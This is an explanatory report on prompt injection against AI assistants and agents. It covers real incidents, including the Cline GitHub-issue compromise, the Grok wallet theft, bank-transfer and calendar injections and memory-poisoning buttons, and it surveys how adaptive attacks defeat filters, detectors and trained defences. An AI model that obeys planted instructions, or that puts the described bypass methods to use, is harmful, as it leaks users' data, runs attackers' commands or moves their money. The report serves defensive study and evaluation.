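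A customer who gets a shop's support assistant to recommend a competitor has used a direct injection. The CV is an indirect injection, and it harms the other applicants as well as the employer. Someone who gets a model to explain how to do something dangerous, when its maker trained it to refuse, has jailbroken it. An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if it overrides an operator's or user's instruction, so tricking a model that has no such instructions is just a jailbreak.

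Companies use the terms "direct injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, while Unit 42 applies "jailbreak" to any wording meant to get past a safeguard. The difference between these attacks and indirect injection matters to an operator because blocking abusive accounts can help against direct injection and jailbreaks, but in an indirect injection the account belongs to the victim.

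### The ways in

The web is the easiest route to study because anyone can publish a page. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, or attempts to promote a business. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found them unsophisticated. Another scan, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on more than 12,000, or about one in 100,000.

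A trustworthy website can also carry an injection, because outsiders write some of its content, including comments and advertisements. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the security company Proofpoint, shows an advertisement with an instruction in its image description, which visitors don't normally see.

E-mail lets an attacker choose the victim. The attacker can put instructions for the model in the message or in an attached file, and Proofpoint shows a PDF that looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Antivirus programs did not flag it because it contained no malicious code, only a sentence addressed to an AI agent. Attackers can also use calendar invitations. In Proofpoint's example, the meeting appeared in the victim's calendar automatically, so an assistant could read the planted agenda before the victim had accepted or even opened the invitation.

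An attacker can manipulate a model through a database field as small as the description of a bank transfer. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Blue41 on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and put an injection in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a personalised phishing message. Blue41 then helped the bank secure the assistant.

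Agents also read descriptions of their tools. A developer can connect an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and when to use it, which the agent needs to choose a tool. Because the tool's maker writes this description, the protocol treats it as untrusted by default, according to Damianakis and Psounis.

An injected instruction can affect later conversations if the assistant saves it to memory, as many assistants do with facts about the user. In February 2026, Microsoft described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. An assistant that saves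 the instruction treats it as the user's own preference and may recommend the company weeks later. Success varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its Copilot assistant.

These buttons don't fit the usual definitions well. The request enters through the user's message, as in a direct injection, but a third party wrote it and the user is the victim.

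An attacker can also corrupt the model before deployment by placing material in its training data. Singh and colleagues treat this poisoning as a separate risk from prompt injection. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, like the sticker that made the street-sign classifier misread a stop sign. An operator who inspects a poisoned model's input may find nothing suspicious, and every product built on the model has the same flaw. But the attacker has to act long before the attack takes effect and can't easily correct a mistake.

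### What an agent's tools add

If the screening model has no tools, the hidden line in the CV can at worst spoil a shortlist. If the model can also send e-mail and open other applications, the candidate might obtain the other applicants' personal data. David C advises developers to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. However, Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that an agent can read malicious content without acting on it.

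A case from February 2026 shows how an attacker can exploit a model's ability to run commands. Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, used Claude to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that people posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed them. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could put instructions in the title of an issue and get Claude to run commands. The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions of the software, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

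On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline emphasises that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that nobody took any user data, but the attacker could have chosen something worse. Cline's account explains how the credential could be stolen but doesn't identify the GitHub issue responsible. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the theft to an issue with a prompt injection in its title.

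Cline could still have prevented the release after the flaw appeared. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and the company did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. Cline has since replaced its permanent publishing credentials and says any future automation of this kind will not be able to run commands. It now compares the old arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to the machine.

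In May 2026, an attacker used an injection to steal money from a wallet that Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had automatically created for Grok, xAI's AI model. Only Grok's account on the social network X controlled the wallet, and nobody at xAI administered it. The attacker sent a coded message on X that led Grok and Bankr's own agent to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had first given the wallet a digital token that unlocked transfers. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the funds.

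Products from large companies have had similar flaws. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the victim clicking on anything, and a second vulnerability that let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot. The vendors confirmed both, but they are weaker evidence of harm than the Cline and Grok cases, in which somebody carried out the theft.

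### How much criminals use it

Criminals have started to sell tools for indirect injection. Proofpoint found them on closed forums at prices from about $150 a month. The tools generate malicious e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and suspects that most criminals have little reason to switch to them while deceiving people still works so well.

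Other companies have found attempts on live websites. Unit 42 reported a page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 injections, apparently meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. It knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real advertising checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten more examples, found by the security firm Forcepoint, whose aims included fraud and stealing access keys. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns that the firm Zscaler described in July 2026. Both pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

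These firms sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit if the threat looks serious, but most of them openly say they have seen few attacks succeed. Google also found few malicious injections in its scans, although the number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scans left out most social media, where the Grok theft took place, and private e-mail, which outsiders cannot search.

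Some legitimate businesses also plant instructions, including the 31 companies that Microsoft found. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop prompting AI agents to hand over data from the user's computer and their own operating instructions. It had used the prompts to combat abuse of its service, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

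## How is resistance to attack measured?

Reports of real attacks don't show how well a system resists them, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Testers therefore attack the system themselves and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. This rate depends on the simulated attacker as well as the system, so it means little without a description of that attacker.

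### Describing the attacker

Testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites for a user. Each web page showed a pop-up with a harmless-looking button that led to a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions, or started a malicious download. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. For one defence, on agents that see only screenshots, the three rates were 76.7%, 0% and 24.3%, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them as the attack success rate. The third rate is higher than the second because a download doesn't require the agent to interact with a page.

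Testers also decide what the attacker knows. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Security engineers prefer to assume that the attacker knows the defence, because designs leak and a good defence should still work when they do. Some tests fall in between, with an attacker who doesn't know the defence but learns from earlier attempts.

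Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels: the attacker may see the model's internal workings, its answers and the probabilities behind them, or only its answers. Someone who plants text on a web page may see even less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thief who can count the payments that arrive in their account but not the attempts that failed.

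Finally, testers set the number of attempts, which can turn a tiny success rate into a large one.

### Scoring the attack and the work

A test must also measure how much the defence reduces the assistant's usefulness. A filter that rejects every document stops every attack, but it also prevents the assistant from doing any work.

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both. It gives an agent a simulated environment, such as a bank or a travel service, with tools that change the simulation when the agent uses them. One of the user's requests is to pay the bill in a particular file. Suppose that the testers add an instruction to that file to send money to another account. After the run, they check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Over many runs, this gives three rates:

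- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.
- **Clean utility:** the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.

An agent can pay the bill a user asked it to pay and also send money to the attacker, so the attack success rate and the utility under attack can add up to more than 100%.

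The attack success rate alone can mislead an operator about whether a defence is worth using. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.3% on AgentDojo's built-in attack, both with no defence and with DRIFT, which restricts an agent's actions to a plan. But DRIFT cut the agent's clean utility from 70.2% to 45.6%, a loss of about a third of its useful work.

### One attempt or a hundred

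The security firm Gray Swan tested how well Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, resists prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. The single-attempt rate alone would suggest that Opus 4.5 is nearly immune, but the hundred-attempt rate is a reason to hesitate before giving it access to a mailbox.

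If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. Gray Swan measured lower rates, with a larger gap at a hundred attempts, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each scenario i has its own chance pᵢ, the measured rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. This average is never higher than the rate calculated from the average chance, and it falls further below that rate the more the scenarios differ.

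The figures almost exactly match a simple mixture in which attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%.

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios equally vulnerable | 37% of scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the 37% might break after a thousand attempts. The attacks may also be similar, so that a scenario that withstands one tends to withstand the rest. In either case, the 4.7% is an average over scenarios that a patient attacker can break and scenarios that withstood every attempt. An operator can't tell from the average which kind their own product resembles.

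This test was static, despite its large budget. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the report a developer publishes about a new model), thousands of expert testers had developed the attacks against various models, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several. Anthropic expects a higher success rate from determined attackers who have time to refine their methods.

The same card includes adaptive tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks as it goes. These results are for agents that operate a computer through its screen:

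| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.5, standard, with safeguards | 0.32% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking, with safeguards | 9.1% | 92.9% |

For Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt by about a third but gave no protection against an attacker with 200 attempts. The rise from 85.7% to 92.9% is probably due to chance. All the rates in the right-hand column are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. The rise would then be a single extra success. Such a small sample also makes the 0.0% for Opus 4.5 weak evidence of immunity. If attackers could break 19% of all similar scenarios, a random set of 14 would still include none of those about 5% of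 the time.

The results also depend on what the agent does. In coding tests, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking rose from 0.3% after one attempt to 10.0% after 200. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly attributes the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% from Gray Swan's other test to the coding tests.

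For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 0% in coding after 200 attempts. For the agent that operates a computer, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. The increase from Opus 4.5's 0.0% may reflect a weaker model or a stronger attacker, and the percentages alone don't show which. Anthropic had announced in the earlier card that it would develop stronger attacks for this test because Opus 4.5 had defeated all the existing ones.

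### Figures for newer models

The published rates for newer models are much lower, but they come from different tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.5 failed 33.6% of the time after ten attempts. That suggests progress, though the two sets of attacks may not be equally hard. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the same statistical argument, the true rate against similar attackers could still be as high as about 2.3%.

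Claude Fable 5 had an attack success rate of 0.41% in adaptive coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). The meaning of these rates depends on their denominator. If a rate r is the share of all attempts that succeed, then with k attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success lies between r and k · r, which for Fable 5 is between 0.41% and 82%. The low end applies if every attempt succeeds in the scenarios where any do, and the high end if no scenario has more than one success.

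If 0.41% were instead a share of scenarios, an attacker with 200 attempts would almost always fail. That reading is less likely, because a share that small requires at least 240 scenarios. The rates published for Opus 4.5 on the coding test after 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fortieth, which suggests that the test had about 40 scenarios.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second figure refers to single attempts, 2.87% of those attempts succeed. That rate can't be compared with Anthropic's figures without knowing how fast it rises when the attacker tries again.

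Low rates can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to search for weaknesses. The security firm PromptArmor built a harder benchmark from long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result is compatible with Opus 5's zero, which covers only the attacks Anthropic's testers tried.

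Jailbreak tests show the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the confirmed successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's refusals.

### Twelve defences tested again

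The strongest evidence against static tests is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. They chose twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They suspected that the attacks had been weak, because many developers had reused old lists of malicious prompts and others had run general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

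The researchers tested each defence separately, following its developers' evaluation and adding some other benchmarks. They attacked the defences with several automated methods and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders can make mistakes or be fooled.

| Type of defence | Names | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
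|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Attack detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Attack detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
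| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed every time |

Static tests had not revealed these weaknesses. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. For Data Sentinel, the researchers measured the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was more than 80%.

On a selected group of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so a typical participant would have scored below 100%. But when thousands of people can attack a defence, the relevant measure is the best attacker's result.

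Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, so the study doesn't show how much effort a real attacker would need. Some automated attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which a product can hide. The benchmarks differed, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

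Adaptive testing can also miss weaknesses in a defence. Ma and colleagues note that image-recognition researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them adaptively. An attack may fail only because the tester didn't try hard enough. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that limits an agent's permissions. It cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe this result as one small-scale data point because they used a single handwritten attack template and tested it on one small model.

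### Benchmarks with an attacker that learns

Expert attackers are expensive, and no two groups attack in the same way. AutoDojo automates the attacks by having a language model revise known ones for six rounds, with only the number of successes as feedback. Ma and colleagues used it to test ten defences and five target models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, three filters performed noticeably worse than in the static test:

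| Filter | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

Published attack success rates against PIGuard therefore vary. It stopped every static attack in this study but failed 28.0% of the time against an attacker with few resources and no inside information, and 71% of the time against the powerful attacker of Nasr and colleagues. The rate also depends on the model behind the filter. When Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

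AutoDojo's six rounds are too few to measure the worst case. It sometimes scored below the static attack, especially against weak defences, partly because the software had to return an injection that differed from all its starting examples. An operator should therefore use the higher of the two results.

Attack success also depends on how specific the user's request is. Without a defence, the static attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests. Under AutoDojo, filters that looked strong in the static test also failed more often on open-ended requests. PIGuard failed in 54.2% of the open-ended cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests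 would therefore understate the risk for people who leave more decisions to the agent.

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a description of the defence, which AutoDojo does not, and up to ten rounds per web page. They built 360 pages from ten real websites. They tested ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and input fields. The adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average for both kinds of agent.

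That average overstates the effect of adaptation. Without any defence, the fixed pop-ups succeeded in 92.0% of runs on the first kind of agent and 89.3% on the second. Most defences hardly changed this, so the adaptive attacker had little left to gain. Several of the same defences had reduced the success rate of an older benchmark's attacks to nearly 0%, but those pop-ups openly stated the malicious task, while the new ones looked like ordinary notices. An unfamiliar kind of attack was enough to defeat most of these defences without being adapted to them.

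Where a defence had worked against fixed attacks, adapting the attacks made them much more successful. Against SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time on agents with the extra list, while adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. On agents that see only screenshots, the rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3%.

The researchers then retrained a different detector on their attack pages. Its failure rate on agents with the extra list fell from 87.0% to 0%, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The 87.0% was measured on fixed attacks, so the drop to 0% doesn't show how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

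### What a 99% filter stops

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the errors a model makes in ordinary use. If the model makes 1,000 errors a month, about ten reach users. The filter doesn't change which errors the model makes, so this hundredfold reduction lasts as long as the kinds of error stay the same.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of attack attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 300, which a program can make in minutes. If the missed 1% is instead a single type of document that the filter always misses, an attacker who finds that type can get through every time.

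The filter is more useful if failed attempts have consequences. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the operator to shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

s / [s + d · (1 − s)]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s) and failed attempts never get the attacker shut out (d = 0), an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. If d is 50%, it falls to about 2%. Logging blocked attempts without acting on them leaves d at zero.

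Limits on attempts work only if the attacker has to practise on the operator's system. Zhang and colleagues showed the pages they had refined against one model, unchanged, to agents running on two others. On average, between 84% and 95% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of agent. An attacker could therefore make hundreds of attempts on a private copy of a similar system, then send the real target only the version that worked.

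A low success rate per attempt can also be enough for an attacker who has no particular victim in mind. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.5 card that a single malicious page can affect any agent that reads it. If a million agents read the page and the attack works on 0.3% of them, the attacker has 3,000 victims without a second attempt.

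## How much do input sanitisation, attack detectors and model training help?

A recruiter who opens the CV with the white text can't see the planted line, but the screening model reads it. An operator can remove such hidden text by cleaning documents before the model receives them, a step security engineers call input sanitisation. Ordinary software does the cleaning by fixed rules, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past it.

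### What cleaning removes

Zero-width Unicode characters don't show on a screen but reach the model like any other character. A program can easily delete them. Ordinary text that a web page hides is harder to remove, because the program has to lay out the page as a browser would, then discard text that is too small, too close in colour to the background, outside the visible area or covered by something else.

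Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give an idea of how much this could remove. They collected 15,387 injections, most of them from the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and the technical headers a server sends with the page. Text hidden by styling brings the invisible share to 87%.

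Careless sanitisation can make models more likely to follow planted instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed such instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Formats that preserved the page's structure lowered the rate to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A program that strips the markup but keeps the hidden text therefore removes a useful clue that the text came from a comment or a header.

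Software can also strip active markup, such as scripts, forms, and images that load from another site. Stripping it from the model's answers would have protected users of the legal assistant Vincent, because the chat window would have shown odd text instead of a fake login screen.

The strictest form of sanitisation rejects anything that doesn't fit an expected format. If a payment system accepts only a number in the "amount" field and only a date in the "due" field, an attacker can't put a sentence in either, but can still enter a false amount. Many fields also have to accept free text, including the description of a bank transfer, where the testers of Bunq's assistant placed their injection.

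None of these rules affects a visible instruction in ordinary words. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against blocking known phrases, such as those telling a model to disregard its instructions, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Even the 444,498 distinct attack instructions that Damianakis and Psounis collected from twenty public datasets don't cover every possible wording.

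Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, but this doesn't show that blocking a short list of phrases would be enough. They found the injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed anything worded differently. Only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in the main scan were real injections, and the rest were harmless text from sources such as tutorials and news articles. Blocking a phrase is still useful as a stopgap. According to Gavish, Google does this against immediate threats because changing a rule is faster than retraining a model.

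### Marking text the model shouldn't obey

If untrusted text has to stay in the input, software can mark it. Microsoft calls this spotlighting, and *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several versions. In the simplest, the operator tells the model that a document will appear between two symbols and not to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the closing symbol can type it into the document so that the text after it appears to be outside the boundary. Another version, datamarking, makes this harder by inserting a symbol throughout the document, including the attacker's text.

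Google tested a similar method on e-mails, inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. This was not how the method was meant to work, and Google's researchers expected it to be weak against attacks in some languages.

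*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple version with boundary symbols on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using five fixed attacks from outside its training. The average attack success rate fell only from 33.3% to 29.1%, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 61.9% to 57.7%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text worked better, cutting attack success to 17.1% while lowering task completion by one percentage point. Both methods failed more than 95% of the time against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

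### A perfect score and a missed attack

Attack detectors screen text before the model acts on it. Most are small models that score each text, and the software blocks any text whose score crosses a threshold.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested two well-known detectors, including Attention Tracker, which monitors whether a model's attention shifts from the intended instruction to a planted one. On a benchmark of seven ordinary language tasks, such as summarising text and spotting spam, Attention Tracker caught every attack and raised no false alarms. On a second set, built from multiple-choice exam questions, it missed 69% of the attacks.

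The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was a perfect 1.00 on both sets. Some threshold would therefore separate attacked from clean texts completely in each set, but the threshold in use was wrong for exam questions. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing what attackers will send.

The other detector, PromptGuard, missed no attacks but flagged 89% of the clean texts in the first set and 84% in the second.

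Jia and colleagues then adapted their attacks to Attention Tracker. They changed only the text between the original document and the planted instruction, which raised the share of attacks the detector missed to 66% on the first set and 100% on the second. The samples were small (50 and 25 cases), but every attack the detector missed also made the model carry out the attacker's task.

### A hundred false alarms for each attack

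Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, or about 100 false alarms for each attack caught.

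In general, if b is the share of documents that are malicious, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

false alarms per attack caught = f · (1 − b) / (r · b)

Recall is fixed at 99% throughout the table. The last column uses the share of pages that contained an injection in the main scan by Khodayari and colleagues.

| False alarm rate | 1 malicious document in 10,000 | 1 in 124,000 |
|---|---|---|
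| 1% | 101 | 1,250 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 125 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 13 |

Raising recall from 99% to 100% hardly changes these numbers, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless documents. A person attackers target may receive a higher proportion of malicious documents, in which case a larger share of the alarms would be real.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how flagged text is handled. If people review the alarms, they will find that 99 in 100 are mistaken and may stop checking carefully. If the software discards flagged text automatically, the agent loses material it may need.

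*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured that loss for fifteen detectors. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. There was no model or attacker, so all the tool outputs were harmless. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of these outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the tool outputs on AgentDojo, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks because a task usually involves several outputs.

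Liu then set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on each benchmark and counted the attacks it caught:

| Detector | BIPIA (e-mails, tables and code) | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its published training data contains 1,116 examples from that benchmark. The test attacks were different, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.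 Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

An operator can therefore learn more from a test on the agent's own data than from a published ranking. False alarm rates are easier to predict, since detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. Some false alarms are also easy to prevent. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default setting, with almost no change in the attacks it caught.

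The best of these detectors look good enough to use, but the tests are too small to show whether false alarms would outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,872 harmless outputs, yet its true false-alarm rate on similar data could still be as high as about 0.16%. At that rate, if one document in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 16 false alarms for each attack, even with 99% recall.

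Documents about security are especially hard to classify. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a common measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold on any of the three designs they tested brought false alarms on this set down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. Training on extra harmless examples that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts like those examples, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so an ordinary company would see fewer false alarms, though a security company might not.

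### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also change the model itself, for example by training it to respect the ranking of sources in OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input, marked by reserved tokens that the software removes from any outside text. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses the same layout but trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores the planted instruction over one that follows it.

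The original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign reported attack success close to zero and no loss of quality, but they relied mainly on a single planted instruction to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues repeated the tests with many different instructions. Each cell below gives the result on the language tasks, then on the exam questions. The attack columns show how well the model performed the attacker's task, where 1.00 means it always did so correctly.

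| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score on ordinary tasks | Handwritten attack | Optimised attack | Optimised and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Training helped a lot against the handwritten attack and much less against the optimised ones. The optimised attacks require access to the model's internals, which someone who plants text for a commercial assistant to read usually lacks. Both defences also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary work. The original evaluations did not show this because they compared the defended models with a weak older model.

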